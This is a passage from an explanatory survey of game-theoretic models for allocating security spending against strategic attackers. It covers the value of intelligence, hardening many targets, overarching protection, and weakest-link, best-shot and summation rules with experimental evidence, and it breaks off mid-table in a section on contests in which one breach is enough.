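A defender can also spend money to find out what the attacker wants. We can compare this with hardening in the earlier two-station example, where losing either station would cost $100 million and an attack on each succeeds with probability e^(−x). Without intelligence, the defender splits the budget evenly, whereas perfect intelligence lets the defender use the attacker's true values to equalize the attacker's expected gain from each station.

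| Hardening budget (units) | Expected loss without intelligence ($m) | Average loss with perfect intelligence ($m) | Extra hardening that would save as much (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 77.9 | 64.2 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 60.7 | 44.9 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 36.8 | 25.1 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 13.5 | 9.0 | 0.81 |

For a budget C, the average saving from intelligence is (100/3) × (e^(−C/2) − e^(−2C)) million dollars. It peaks at just under $16 million when the budget is about 0.9 units, because a defender with less has little money to redirect and one with more has already protected both stations well. Intelligence is the better purchase whenever it costs less than the extra hardening in the last column. That amount keeps rising with the budget because each added unit of hardening also saves less. Real intelligence is seldom perfect, so it would be worth less than these figures.

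Nikoofal and Gümüs, in *On the Value of Terrorist's Private Information*, also find that the value of information first rises and then falls with the budget. It is zero if the budget is ample or if the defender's existing beliefs lead to the right allocation. They compare the value to a government of learning which target an attacker prefers with that of learning whether the attacker is strategic. A nonstrategic attacker in their model picks a target regardless of its protection and adjusts only the effort put into the attack.

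In most of Nikoofal and Gümüs's numerical examples, knowing whether the attacker responds to defences is more useful than knowing which target it prefers. A defender should spread money to make the targets equally attractive to a strategic attacker, but concentrate it on the preferred target of a nonstrategic one, so the wrong plan does much worse. Knowing the preferred target can be more useful if the attacker is probably nonstrategic and prefers the less valuable target. Nikoofal and Gümüs cite the September 11 attacks as evidence that nonstrategic attackers exist, because the attacks involved New York and Boston, both among the leading recipients of federal security grants from 2000 to 2008. This evidence is weak because most of that period came after the attacks.

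A defender who is wrong about the attacker's aims can lose much of the benefit of protection. *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience* (2019) gives an example in which the defender protects between one and ten airports against a single attack. The paper's measure of how much defence helps averages 11 per cent if the attacker chooses airports by number of departures, as the defender expects. It drops to about 5 per cent if the attacker chooses by population and the defender does not know this.

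Partial information can also help. In *Smooth Information Gathering in Two-Player Noncooperative Games* (2024), a defender who learns which of three directions the attacker prefers puts all resources there. A defender who investigates only one direction and finds nothing can rule it out and divide resources between the other two.

*Characterizing the interplay between information and strength in Blotto games* (Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues, 2019) models a contest in which the weaker player knows exactly what each battlefield is worth, while the stronger player knows only the probabilities of the possible values. Knowing the values always improves the weaker player's guaranteed result, by an amount that depends on its strength.

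Brethouwer, van Ginkel and Lindelauf (2024), in *General Lotto Games with Scouts*, studied information about the opponent's forces instead of its aims. In their game, each side has to keep to its budget only on average, and with probability u, scouts reveal what the enemy has sent to a field. An outnumbered side whose strength is a fraction s of the enemy's wins with probability (u + s)/2, provided u is no greater than s. With half the enemy's strength and no scouts, it wins 25 per cent of the time. Scouts that succeed half the time raise this to 50 per cent, the same as doubling its forces would.

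Detection is most useful where the defender would otherwise do too little. *Optimizing Preventive and Reactive Defense Resource Allocation with Uncertain Sensor Signals* (2025) finds that a sensor on part of a network is most valuable when the defender puts the prior probability of a compromise there at about 10 per cent. If the probability is much higher, the defender would prepare even without the sensor, and if it is much lower, there is rarely a compromise to detect.

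Defenders can also learn from attacks. Wang and Bier's 2011 model updates the defender's beliefs about the attacker's weights after each actual or attempted attack. *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (2026) applies the same idea to virtual power plants, networks of small energy sources run as one plant. The operator starts with a range of possible attackers and revises their probabilities as detections come in.

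### When the attacker's resources are also unknown

In Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson's model, the probability that an attack succeeds depends only on the target's hardening, not on the attacker's effort. *Choosing What to Protect When Attacker Resources and Asset Valuations Are Uncertain* (Hausken, 2014) makes this probability depend on both sides' efforts and assumes that the defender knows neither how the attacker values the targets nor what resources it has. Hausken's defender has no fixed budget and pays for whatever hardening it chooses.

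When the defender doesn't know the attacker's resources, a stronger attacker may justify either more or less defence. In Hausken's main example, each of two targets is worth 10 to the defender, and the attacker's resources are equally likely to be anything from zero to some maximum. As that maximum grows, the defender's best spending on each target rises to about 1.1 at a maximum of 2.34, then falls to about 0.55 at 10. A weak attacker calls for little defence, and most spending against a very strong one would be wasted. If the side with the larger effort wins much more reliably than in the main example, the defender spends nothing once the maximum passes 5.35.

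Hausken also presents the model as qualifying the "too secure" result. Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson had found that extra protection at one target could leave the defender worse off unless the other target was also better protected. In Hausken's model this need not happen if one target has a low value or is expensive to defend. The two results conflict less than this suggests, because the original concerns a target that is already almost safe and ignores the cost of protection, while Hausken's formula describes the first spending on an undefended target and includes that cost.

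Wang's dissertation adds that the attacker's capability matters more at some targets than at others. Even a weak group may get lucky with an improvised bomb at an unprotected civilian building, but only a capable one is likely to succeed against a hardened military base. A defender who is very unsure how capable the attacker is may not need a precise account of the attacker's aims. Wang therefore suggests that intelligence agencies might reasonably investigate what attackers can do before investigating what they want.

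## How the cost of hardening grows with the number of targets

Most of the examples so far have two or three targets, but the American asset database held 77,069. Bier extends the two-target model to any number of targets, N. Like the legislature described earlier, the defender has no fixed budget and minimises the sum of spending and expected loss. All the targets are worth the same to the defender and cost the same to protect. The attacker may prefer some targets to others, but the defender doesn't know which.

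Bier finds that a central defender facing one attack should protect none of the targets once there are enough of them. Because the defender cannot tell them apart, the chance that the attack falls on any one of them is 1/N. Protecting a target costs the same when there are 10,000 as when there are ten, but the protection is a thousand times less likely to be needed. Deflection doesn't help either, because an attack driven away from one target falls on another that is just as valuable. (An owner who cared about only one of the targets would gain from driving the attack elsewhere, and might keep spending.)

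### One attack and a thousand targets

An illustration with invented numbers shows where hardening stops being worthwhile. Suppose that a successful attack does damage v of $1 billion, that a unit of hardening costs c, or $1 million, at each target, and that x units cut the success probability to e^(−x). The defender hardens every target equally, since the attacker could otherwise go to a weaker one. The total cost is

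cNx + ve^(−x).

The first term is spending and the second is the expected loss. Only the first grows with N, because there is one attack however many targets there are. The defender should add hardening until a little more at every target costs as much as the loss it prevents, so that cN = ve^(−x). The best level of hardening is therefore

x = ln(v/cN),

where cN is the cost of one unit at every target.

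| Number of targets | Hardening per target (units) | Total spending ($m) | Expected loss ($m) | Total cost ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.61 | 46 | 10 | 56 |
| 100 | 2.30 | 230 | 100 | 330 |
| 368 | 1.00 | 368 | 368 | 736 |
| 500 | 0.69 | 347 | 500 | 847 |
| 800 | 0.22 | 179 | 800 | 979 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Spending rises at first because there are more targets to cover. It peaks at 368 targets and then falls as the defender spends less on each one. With 1,000 targets, the first dollar spent on a target prevents only a dollar of expected loss, and with more targets it prevents less. From 1,000 targets on, the defender does best to spend nothing and accept an expected loss of $1 billion.

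A government might instead set a fixed standard of protection, such as a 10 per cent chance that an attack succeeds. Meeting that standard takes 2.3 units at every target, so the cost grows in proportion to the number of targets. The cost would be $230 million for 100 targets, $2.3 billion for 1,000 and $23 billion for 10,000. The expected saving would be $900 million in each case.

Real countries have far more than 1,000 possible targets. *Assessing Measures Designed to Protect the Homeland* (Mueller, 2010) cites about five million commercial buildings and 590,000 highway overpasses in the United States. If one $1 billion attack could hit any of the buildings, spending more than $200 on each would cost more than the attack.

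Mueller therefore proposes comparing every protective measure with a "null case", in which the government spends nothing on protection and uses the savings to rebuild and to compensate victims. This approach works best for property, such as the Pentagon, which was repaired fairly soon after September 11. Money cannot replace people who are killed, and Mueller would also count the emotional and psychological harm an attack causes.

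### What does a unit of hardening cost?

The number of targets at which hardening stops being worthwhile depends on the ratio of v to c. If each unit cost $100,000 instead of $1 million, the defender in the illustration would keep hardening until there were 10,000 targets. If each unit cost $10 million, the defender would stop at 100.

Bier and Jamshidi (2010), in *Cost-effectiveness of Investments in Defense of Critical Infrastructure*, tried to find out what such spending had achieved in Wisconsin. The state gave them a list of sites, the amount spent at each (from nothing to $485,000), and each site's risk score before and after the spending. For a site outside the transport sector with an initial score of 50 out of 100, their fitted equation gives a risk reduction of about 13 per cent for $100,000.

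In the same equation, each extra $100,000 is associated with 17 per cent less risk reduction, other things being equal. Bier and Jamshidi take this as a sign that value for money varied widely between sites, and stress that it does not mean spending made sites more dangerous. A site that started with a score ten points higher achieved about 50 per cent more risk reduction, probably because it had obvious weaknesses that were easy to fix. Wisconsin Watch (2011) describes a 2009 analysis of state data that also found the best value in easy fixes, such as putting a fence around a previously unfenced store of hazardous materials.

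A single figure for c therefore leaves out large differences between security measures. A cheap lock or fence may be worth buying for many thousands of targets when cameras and guards are not. The Wisconsin figures are also a weak guide to how often an attack would succeed, because the scores came from the kind of risk assessment that Brown and Cox criticised, and nobody tested them by attacking the sites.

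### One exceptional target

Real targets differ in value, so Bier adds an exceptional target that is worth more to the defender, the attacker or both. If the attacker is more likely to strike this target than any other single one, the defender should protect only this target once there are enough ordinary ones. This can be true even if an attack on it is unlikely, and even if the defender values it less than the others.

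In the illustration, suppose one target is worth $10 billion to both sides and at least 1,000 others are worth $1 billion each. Without hardening, the attacker strikes the $10 billion target and the defender loses its full value. Spending $2.3 million to harden it lowers the attacker's expected gain there to $1 billion, the same as anywhere else. That saves the defender $9 billion, and it costs no more with a million ordinary targets than with a thousand. To reduce the loss further, the defender would have to harden every target, which is not worth the money.

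Bier gives the example of a country with one large water system in its capital and many small ones elsewhere. An attacker might be torn between the publicity of striking the capital and the ease of striking a small town. Even then, the attacker would be unlikely to choose any particular small town because there are so many, so small targets may be safer than large ones.

Bier shows that, under certain conditions, the defender should leave every target undefended once N is large enough, however valuable the exceptional target is, if the attacker is no more likely to choose that target than any other. If the attacker in the illustration chose at random among 10,000 targets, the first dollar spent on the $10 billion target would prevent only a dollar of expected loss.

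The value of hardening therefore depends largely on how attackers choose targets. Mueller argues that home-grown terrorists often pick whatever is convenient, and suggests that the two men who tried to ram Glasgow airport with a car full of explosives in 2007 chose it because they lived nearby. If most attackers behave like this, the case for protecting even famous targets is weak. If they care about fame or casualties, it makes sense to protect a short list of sites, and good intelligence about attackers' aims helps the defender choose them.

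According to Wisconsin Watch, Wisconsin officials ranked the state's critical sites between 2005 and 2007 and concentrated on the 42 with the highest risk. Other federal money went to much less obvious places. Fountain City, with 859 residents, received nearly $40,000 in port-security money to upgrade its boat patrol, and its police bought a pickup truck to tow the boat.

Bier suggests that public attitudes may also affect how well a government can concentrate its spending. If people demand protection against every conceivable attack, the cost could damage the economy. If they come to see some attacks as unavoidable or less than catastrophic, the government can concentrate on the worst attacks. Bier acknowledges that this goes beyond what the model strictly implies.

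### Making attacks less worthwhile

A defender with too many targets to harden can try to raise the attacker's opportunity cost, K, which applies wherever the attacker strikes. K includes the people and money an attack uses up, and it can also include the expected damage from retaliation, the loss of foreign aid or goodwill, and the lost chance to attack somebody else.

Hardening can deter an attacker with such a cost, and Bier finds that the best level of hardening first rises with K and then falls. Raising K from a low level makes hardening more useful because it makes deterrence achievable. Once K is high, an attack is unlikely anyway, so the defender would be paying for protection it would probably never need.

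The example with 1,000 targets shows both effects. Suppose the attacker and defender both value each target at v = $1 billion, and the attacker attacks only if the expected gain exceeds K. To deter an attack, the defender needs ln(v/K) units of hardening at every target.

| K ($m) | Cost of deterring the attack ($m) | Best hardening per target (units) | Defender's total cost ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
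| 100 | 2,303 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1,204 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 400 | 916 | 0.92 | 916 |
| 600 | 511 | 0.51 | 511 |
| 800 | 223 | 0.22 | 223 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When K is below $368 million, deterring the attack would cost the defender more than suffering it, so the defender spends nothing. At $368 million, the best level of hardening jumps to one unit per target, then declines to zero as K approaches $1 billion. In Bier's model, the defender is unsure of the attacker's values, so a higher K makes an attack less likely, but there is no precise value at which it rules one out.

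The more targets there are, the larger K must be before deterring an attack by hardening costs less than accepting it. With 10,000 targets, K would have to exceed $905 million.

Bier uses the same reasoning to interpret the rise in American security spending after September 11. The attacks revealed that al-Qaeda's opportunity cost was lower than Americans had believed, so more defence became worthwhile. Allies, by contrast, would lose so much by attacking each other that they spend little on defences against one another.

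A government can raise K by threatening retaliation, organising sanctions or rewarding groups that refrain from violence. It can also improve intelligence to make interdiction (finding and stopping attackers before they strike) more likely. Bier thinks these efforts may do more good than hardening when there are many targets, and expects attempts to guard every bridge or inspect every container to be futile.

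The model treats all these costs to the attacker as interchangeable, though Bier doubts they are in practice. It also doesn't estimate how much any particular policy would raise K, so it cannot show that a dollar spent on diplomacy or intelligence would do more than a dollar spent on fences.

### Protecting every target at once

Intelligence and border control can also stop an attack that is already under way, so they are examples of the overarching protection in Powell's framework. In a common version of the model, an attack must get past the overarching measure and then past the target's own hardening, so its chance of success is the product of the probabilities of getting past each.

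The defender pays for an overarching measure once, whatever the number of targets. In the $1 billion illustration, suppose z units of border control let an attack through with probability e^(−z), and each unit costs $100 million. One unit protects as much as a unit of hardening at every target, so border control is cheaper once there are more than 100 targets. The best amount is 2.3 units, and the defender's total cost is then $330 million whether there are 1,000 targets or a million.

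Haphuriwat and Bier (2011), in *Trade-offs between target hardening and overarching protection*, model how to divide resources between hardening individual targets and one overarching measure that protects them all. The model includes natural disasters as well as attacks. They argue that officials may find it fairly easy to decide which buildings to harden, but hard to compare the benefit of strengthening a building with the benefit of reducing the chance that somebody smuggles a weapon across the border.

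The model was applied to critical assets in Wisconsin with risk scores between 43 and 56. In some cases, the best allocation did substantially better than the historical budget. Because their scores fall in a narrow range, these assets are fairly similar to the near-identical targets in Bier's large-N result.

Haphuriwat and Bier used power-law curves for the success probability, of the form

p = [α/(α + x)]^κ,

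where α and κ determine how much protection a given sum buys. With α and κ both equal to 1, this is the curve p = 1/(1 + x) from the first example of hardening.

Curves of this kind usually lead the defender to buy some of each kind of protection. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the defender has $100 million, that hardening follows p = 1/(1 + x) with x in millions of dollars per target, and that $100 million of overarching protection would stop half of all attacks. This corresponds to an α of 100 for the overarching measure. If all targets are equally valuable, the best division is as follows:

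| Number of targets | Spent on hardening ($m) | Spent on overarching protection ($m) | Success probability (%) | Success probability with hardening alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| 50 | 75 | 25 | 32 | 33 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 44 | 50 |
| 150 | 25 | 75 | 49 | 60 |
| 200 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 67 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 91 |

With few targets, the overarching measure adds almost nothing. With 200 or more, the defender should spend the whole budget on it, and adding more targets does not make the defender worse off.

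Overarching measures often cover only part of a country. In *A Decomposable Resource Allocation Model with Generalized Overarching Protections*, Yolmeh, Baykal-Gürsoy and Bier therefore include some measures that cover a group of cities and others that cover targets within one city. In an experiment with targets of equal value, they increased the number of targets per city. The best share of spending on overarching protection rose and the share on hardening fell, until both stopped changing.

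Adding cities had a less regular effect. The share for measures covering several cities rose, the share for measures within a city fell, and hardening's share rose and then fell. When Yolmeh and colleagues made the city-level measures slightly more cost-effective, the pattern for those measures and for hardening changed. They conclude that planners need accurate estimates of how well each kind of protection works, but the Wisconsin data suggest these are hard to get.

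Yolmeh and colleagues also give an example without overarching protection, in which a defender divides 100 units between a city with ten targets and a city with one. The best plan gives 96.84 units to the first city and 3.16 to the second, which makes the expected damage from an attack 1.94 in each. Reducing that damage further would cost about 24 times as much in the first city as in the second. Some of that gap arises because most of the ten targets are also more valuable than the single one.

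An overarching measure helps only against attackers who cannot avoid it. Border control does not stop home-grown terrorists, whom Mueller considers the main source of danger within the United States. Attackers from abroad may also find a way around it. Bier gives the example of an American programme that screened containers at the foreign ports that shipped 80 per cent of those entering the country. The programme might achieve nothing if attackers could switch to the remaining ports.

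Wisconsin eventually changed its spending in a way consistent with these models. Wisconsin Watch reports that the state shifted money from protecting individual sites to emergency response, training and intelligence sharing, which can help wherever an attack or disaster occurs. Falling federal grants were part of the reason, so the change is only weak evidence that officials accepted the theoretical argument.

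### Why the number of attacks matters

The attacker in Bier's model can strike only once, perhaps because the attack would use up its resources or lead to its capture. Yolmeh and colleagues also assume a single adversary who strikes a single target. Because only one target is struck, each target's chance of attack falls as 1/N, and the loss in the illustration never exceeds $1 billion, even if the defender leaves a million targets unprotected.

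Whether hardening is worthwhile depends on the number of attacks during the life of the defences. If barriers last 20 years and face one attack each year, hardening in the illustration would be worthwhile for up to 20,000 targets instead of 1,000, ignoring interest and upkeep. If an attacker could strike many targets at the same time, the loss could grow with the number of targets, and the argument for leaving them all undefended would no longer hold.

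## Weakest-link, best-shot and summation rules

The models so far have a single defender who can move money from one target to another. Often, though, several parties protect something they share, and each decides how much to contribute. A party may then free ride on protection that others pay for. How much it does so depends on how the parties' efforts combine.

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer compared what people contribute under the weakest-link, best-shot and summation rules. If x₁, x₂, …, xₙ are the efforts of n parties and X is the protection they all receive, the rules are:

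- weakest link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- best shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- summation: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

Guikema (2009), in *Game Theoretic Risk Analysis of Security Threats*, describes examples of the weakest-link and best-shot rules. In the weakest-link example, every citizen of a circular island looks after one section of a shared dike. In the best-shot example, every citizen of a country runs an interceptor that could shoot down an incoming missile, and one hit saves them all. For summation, Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, suggests a city wall whose strength depends on the combined work of its builders.

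Many real cases lie between these rules. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985) describes a family of rules that rank the efforts from smallest to largest and give the smaller ones more weight. With efforts of 1, 2 and 3, the weakest-link rule gives protection of 1 and the summation rule gives 6. A rule with weights of 1, ½ and ¼ gives 2.75.

### Three companies and one network

Suppose three companies share a computer network, and a successful attack would cost each of them $10 million. The attack succeeds with probability e^(−X). A company that makes x units of effort pays x²/2 million dollars, so each further unit costs more than the last. The table compares what the companies do when each considers only its own costs with what they would do to minimise their combined costs, including expected losses.

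| Rule | Efforts chosen separately | Efforts in the best joint plan | Success probability, separate choices (%) | Success probability, joint plan (%) | Avoidable cost ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | 1.75, 1.75, 1.75 | 1.75, 1.75, 1.75 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 0 |
| Summation | 0.83, 0.83, 0.83 | 1.10, 1.10, 1.10 | 8.3 | 3.7 | 0.60 |
| Best shot | 1.75, 0, 0 | 2.49, 0, 0 | 17.5 | 8.3 | 1.17 |

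Under the summation rule, each company pays the full cost of an extra unit of effort but receives only a third of the benefit, so it makes too little effort. Total protection is 25 per cent below the best level. Under the best-shot rule, only one company acts. It has the same problem, and protection is 30 per cent below the best level. The other two companies do nothing, because any effort smaller than the largest is wasted.

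Under the weakest-link rule, a company that cuts its effort below the others' also cuts its own protection, so it cannot free ride. Raising protection requires all three companies to do more. Each then pays a third of the cost and gets a third of the benefit, so each wants the level of protection that is best for the group.

Even under the best joint plan, the weakest-link rule still costs the companies a combined $9.8 million, compared with $5.6 million under the best-shot rule and $2.9 million under summation, because all three companies have to pay for the same protection.

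### Why weakest-link games have many equilibria

The companies may also fail to reach the best level. If two put in one unit of effort each, the third gains nothing by putting in more and loses protection by putting in less. The same is true of any common level from zero to 1.75, so each of these levels is an equilibrium. At zero, the attack is certain to succeed and the companies lose $30 million.

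Hirshleifer expected the parties to settle at the highest equilibrium, which is the most that the least willing party would contribute. Varian agrees that this is the natural outcome, since everyone prefers it to the other equilibria. If the parties act in turn and can see earlier contributions, it is the only equilibrium, because the first to act can choose the highest level knowing that the others will match it.

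Hausken (2007) notes in *Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems* that the three rules resemble three well-known games. The weakest-link rule, as in the island example, often produces a coordination game, in which people want to do whatever the others do. If a complete dike is worth its cost, either everybody builds or nobody does.

The missile case often resembles chicken, in which each player hopes somebody else will give way. One citizen pays to shoot down the missile and is left worse off than the free riders. Summation often produces a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by not contributing, whatever the others do, although all would gain if everyone contributed.

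### Whose costs and benefits decide the outcome

Varian applies the rules to computer systems whose reliability depends on the efforts of many programmers and administrators. Party *i* gains vᵢ if the system works and pays cᵢ for each unit of effort. Its willingness to contribute depends on the ratio vᵢ/cᵢ.

For example, suppose a successful attack costs a bank $20 million and its software supplier $4 million. A unit of effort costs the bank $1 million and the supplier $0.5 million, so their ratios of loss to unit cost are 20 and 8. If the attack succeeds with probability e^(−X), the bank acting alone would put in ln 20 ≈ 3.00 units of effort, and the supplier acting alone would put in ln 8 ≈ 2.08.

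Under the summation rule, the party with the highest ratio makes all the effort. The bank spends $3 million and the supplier free rides. This is inefficient, because the supplier can do the same work for half the price. In the best joint plan, the supplier alone makes 3.87 units of effort for $1.9 million, which cuts the attack's chance of success to 2.1 per cent, from 5 per cent when the bank does the work.

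Under the weakest-link rule, the party with the lowest ratio determines the level for everyone. The bank has no reason to exceed the supplier's 2.08 units, although 2.77 units each would be best for the pair. The three companies reached the best level only because they were identical.

Varian treats the best-shot rule as equivalent to summation when each unit of effort costs the same. The best joint plan is the same under both rules, but in this example the best-shot rule has a second equilibrium, in which the supplier acts alone. Once the supplier has put in 2.08 units of effort, the bank expects to lose $2.5 million if it makes no effort itself. To reduce that loss, it would have to repeat all of the supplier's work before adding anything, and even its best level of effort would bring its total cost to $4 million, so it makes none.

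The order of moves can also weaken protection. If the bank moves first under the summation rule, it can contribute nothing and leave the supplier to make 2.08 units of effort. This saves the bank $1.5 million but raises the attack's chance of success from 5 per cent to 12.5 per cent. Varian advises letting the party with the lower ratio move first, because it will contribute nothing and the other party will then make the effort.

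If everyone values the system equally but their costs of effort differ, adding parties tends to make the system more reliable under the summation rule and less reliable under the weakest-link rule. Reliability is determined by the party with the lowest cost under summation and by the party with the highest cost under the weakest-link rule. A larger group is likely to have both a lower minimum cost and a higher maximum cost than a small one.

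### Whom to fine

Under the summation rule, Varian would fine the party with the lowest cost of effort if the system fails, with the fine equal to everyone else's losses. In the example, the supplier would face a fine of $20 million in addition to its own loss of $4 million, and would choose the efficient 3.87 units. The same fine works under the best-shot rule.

A court could instead make the supplier pay the $20 million to the bank as compensation, a rule known as strict liability. This also works in Varian's model, because the bank should do nothing anyway. But Varian expects that in practice each failure would attract many plaintiffs seeking as much compensation as possible, and a party that stands to receive too much might want the system to fail.

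Strict liability fails under the weakest-link rule. A bank that expects full compensation has no reason to protect itself, and its lack of effort leaves the whole system exposed. Varian recommends a negligence rule instead. The court sets a standard of care, here 2.77 units, and a party that falls short must pay the other's losses if the system fails. If one party meets the standard, the other's best choice is to meet it too. Some lower equilibria remain, but a published standard gives both parties a reason to expect the better equilibrium.

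### What happens in the laboratory

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1987) tested all three rules in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, with players either moving in turn or submitting sealed bids at the same time. When players moved in turn, the results strongly supported the prediction that free riding would be mildest under the weakest-link rule and most severe under the best-shot rule. With sealed bids, players' behaviour only partly approached the theoretical ideal.

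*What Makes an Allocation Fair* (Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund, 2002) compared Harrison and Hirshleifer's best-shot game with two summation games. Its 126 participants came from economics courses at the University of Wisconsin. In each of 14 rounds, two players called Red and Blue could buy units of a shared investment at ten cents each. A selfish Red would buy nine units if Blue bought none, and a selfish Blue would buy eight if Red bought none. Their combined earnings would be highest with 17 units.

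In the two games where Red moves first, theory predicts that Red buys nothing and earns $1.14, while Blue buys eight units and earns $0.35. When the players choose at the same time under summation, it predicts that Red buys nine and Blue buys none.

| Game | Average shared investment, all rounds (units) | Average shared investment, last five rounds (units) | Pairs at the predicted outcome, last five rounds (%) |
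|---|---|---|---|
| Summation, simultaneous | 8.55 | 7.16 | 1 |
| Summation, Red first | 7.15 | 6.55 | 17 |
| Best shot, Red first | 6.86 | 7.33 | 61 |

The shared investment was about half the ideal or less in all three games, but players split the cost very differently from game to game. Red and Blue contributed similar amounts under summation, while under best shot 10 of the 21 Reds bought nothing in any of the last five rounds.

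Andreoni and colleagues attribute the difference to what a fair-minded player could do under each rule. Under summation, a contribution from Red makes the result more equal and leaves Blue better off, whereas under best shot, a small contribution from Red is wasted if Blue buys more. The extreme free riding that Varian predicts under summation may therefore be rare among people who care about fairness, though these players had only small sums at stake.

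The weakest-link rule looks much less benign when people do not know how much protection is enough. In *One bad apple spoils the barrel*, Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024) put university students in Vienna into groups of ten and gave each student 20 tokens. If a group missed a threshold, every member lost €15. Under the weakest-link rule, each member had to contribute at least the threshold, which was 15 tokens when they knew it. Under summation, the group's total contribution had to be at least ten times the threshold.

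Some groups knew only that the threshold lay within a range. For the weakest-link groups, the narrow range was 14 to 16 tokens and the wide range was 10 to 20. Before contributing, the students told each other how much they intended to give, although nobody had to keep the pledge. The groups' average chances of reaching the threshold were:

| Rule | Known threshold (%) | Narrow range (%) | Wide range (%) |
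|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | 90 | 46 | 15 |
| Summation | 60 | 74 | 50 |

Equilibrium theory would suggest a different pattern, because with the wide range the summation game has no symmetric equilibrium except zero contributions, while the weakest-link game has one at every level from 10 to 20 tokens. But average contributions hardly changed under either rule. The weakest-link groups failed because of a few students. With the wide range, 5 per cent contributed nothing, and one such person in a group of ten guarantees failure. Under summation, generous members could make up for a free rider.

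Pledges helped most when the students knew the threshold. In that case, 90 per cent of weakest-link groups would have reached it with pledges, compared with only 30 per cent without. In the wide range, pledges raised the average chance of reaching it from 2 per cent to 15 per cent. Each condition had only eight to ten groups. Earlier experiments by other researchers found that uncertainty also did great damage under summation, so the contrast between the rules may be less stable than it appears in the table.

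### Series and parallel systems

Engineers similarly distinguish series systems, which fail if any part fails, from parallel systems, which fail only if all their parts fail. If three parts each work 90 per cent of the time and fail independently, a series system works 0.9³, or 73 per cent, of the time, and a parallel system works 1 − 0.1³, or 99.9 per cent, of the time. The series figure is lower than that of any single part because any of the three may fail by chance. The weakest-link rule applies exactly when an attacker has one attempt and uses it on the worst-protected part.

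Bier, Nagaraj and Abhichandani (2005), in *Protection of simple series and parallel systems with components of different values*, use game theory to work out how a single defender should allocate protection among the parts of a series or parallel system. The best allocation depends on the system's structure, how much protection a dollar buys at each part, and the attacker's goals and constraints. In a series system, the defender should equalize the expected damage from attacks on the parts it protects.

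This levelling has to count the loss of the whole system as well as the part. Suppose a pipeline has a control centre worth $20 million and a pumping station worth $5 million, and losing either would stop the pipeline and cost another $100 million. A successful attack would then cost $120 million at the control centre and $105 million at the pumping station. If x units of hardening cut an attack's probability of success to e^(−x), the control centre should get only 0.13 units more than the pumping station. If the two sites were independent, the difference would be 1.39 units.

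A small initial weakness at the pumping station would reverse the order. In *Protecting Complex Infrastructures Against Strategic Attackers*, Hausken (2007) cites Bier and colleagues' finding that a less valuable but more vulnerable part may deserve more investment because it is more likely to be attacked.

In a parallel system, the defender has more choice about where to spend. If either of two pumps can keep the pipeline running, an attacker must disable both, and succeeds with probability e^(−x₁) × e^(−x₂), or e^(−(x₁ + x₂)). Only the total hardening, x₁ + x₂, affects the pipeline's safety, so the defender should buy it at whichever pump it costs less per unit.

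In *Optimal Resource Allocation for Security in Reliability Systems*, Azaiez and Bier (2004) consider an attacker who attacks the parts of a system one at a time. The defender's spending on a part raises the cost of attacking it but does not change the attack's chance of success. The attacker continues until the system fails or can no longer be disabled, and chooses the order of attacks with the lowest expected cost. The defender tries to make that cost as high as possible.

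Suppose an attempt on either pump costs the attacker $1 million and has a 90 per cent chance of disabling the old pump but only a 50 per cent chance of disabling the new one. Each pump can be attacked once. An attacker who starts with the new pump pays $1.5 million on average, because half the time the attempt fails and attacking the old pump would then be pointless. Starting with the old pump costs $1.9 million on average.

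The defender should therefore spend first on the new pump, which is the stronger one. Making an attempt on it a dollar more expensive raises the attacker's expected cost by a dollar, compared with 50 cents for the old pump. The new pump remains the best place to spend until an attempt on it costs $5 million, when the attacker becomes indifferent about which pump to try first. If the pipeline needed both pumps, the attacker would start with the old one, and the defender should strengthen that one first.

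For systems that combine both structures, Azaiez and Bier treat each group of parts as a single part and apply the same procedure at every level. They assume that a dollar spent on defense adds the same amount to the attacker's cost at every part. They acknowledge that the model suits some threats poorly, such as computer attacks that cost the attacker almost nothing.

Where a designer puts spare parts also matters. Suppose a pipeline has two stages, and each part survives an attack with probability 50 per cent. With two interchangeable parts at each stage, the pipeline survives with probability (1 − 0.5²)², or 56 per cent. If the same four parts form two separate pipelines, at least one survives with probability 1 − (1 − 0.5²)², or 44 per cent. In Hausken's model, where both sides choose their efforts, the defender also prefers spares at every stage, and the attacker prefers separate chains.

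### The attacker's side of the weakest link

Hausken also proves that a defender's problem in a series system is the attacker's problem in a parallel system. In a series system, the defender must hold every part, which is a weakest-link problem, while the attacker needs only one success, which is a best-shot problem. The roles reverse in a parallel system, where the attacker has to disable every part.

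This difference affects how much each side spends when both consist of several people. In Chowdhury and Topolyan's *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (2016), the defenders' lowest effort competes with the attackers' highest. Only one attacker makes any effort, while all the defenders have to make the same effort. If ten defenders and ten attackers each value winning at 100, each defender spends 25 in the best equilibrium for the defenders, or 250 in total. The active attacker spends 25, and each side wins half the time.

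## Contests in which one breach is enough

Under the weakest-link rule, the attacker wins by breaching any one target. The defender's disadvantage depends on how many targets the attacker tries. Suppose each target has a 99 per cent chance of holding against an attempt. An attacker who makes only one attempt fails 99 per cent of the time, whether there are ten targets or 10,000. If the attacker tries all n targets and the attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance that every target holds is 0.99ⁿ, which falls quickly as n grows.

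The table also shows how reliable each target must be for a 95 per cent chance that all of them hold, and how much hardening this takes if x units cut an attack's chance of success to e^(−x).

| Number of targets | Chance that all hold if each holds with probability 0.99 | Probability needed at each for a 95% chance that all hold | Hardening per target (units) | Total hardening (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
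| 10 | 0.90 | 0.995 | 5.3 | 53 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.9995 | 7.6 | 758 |
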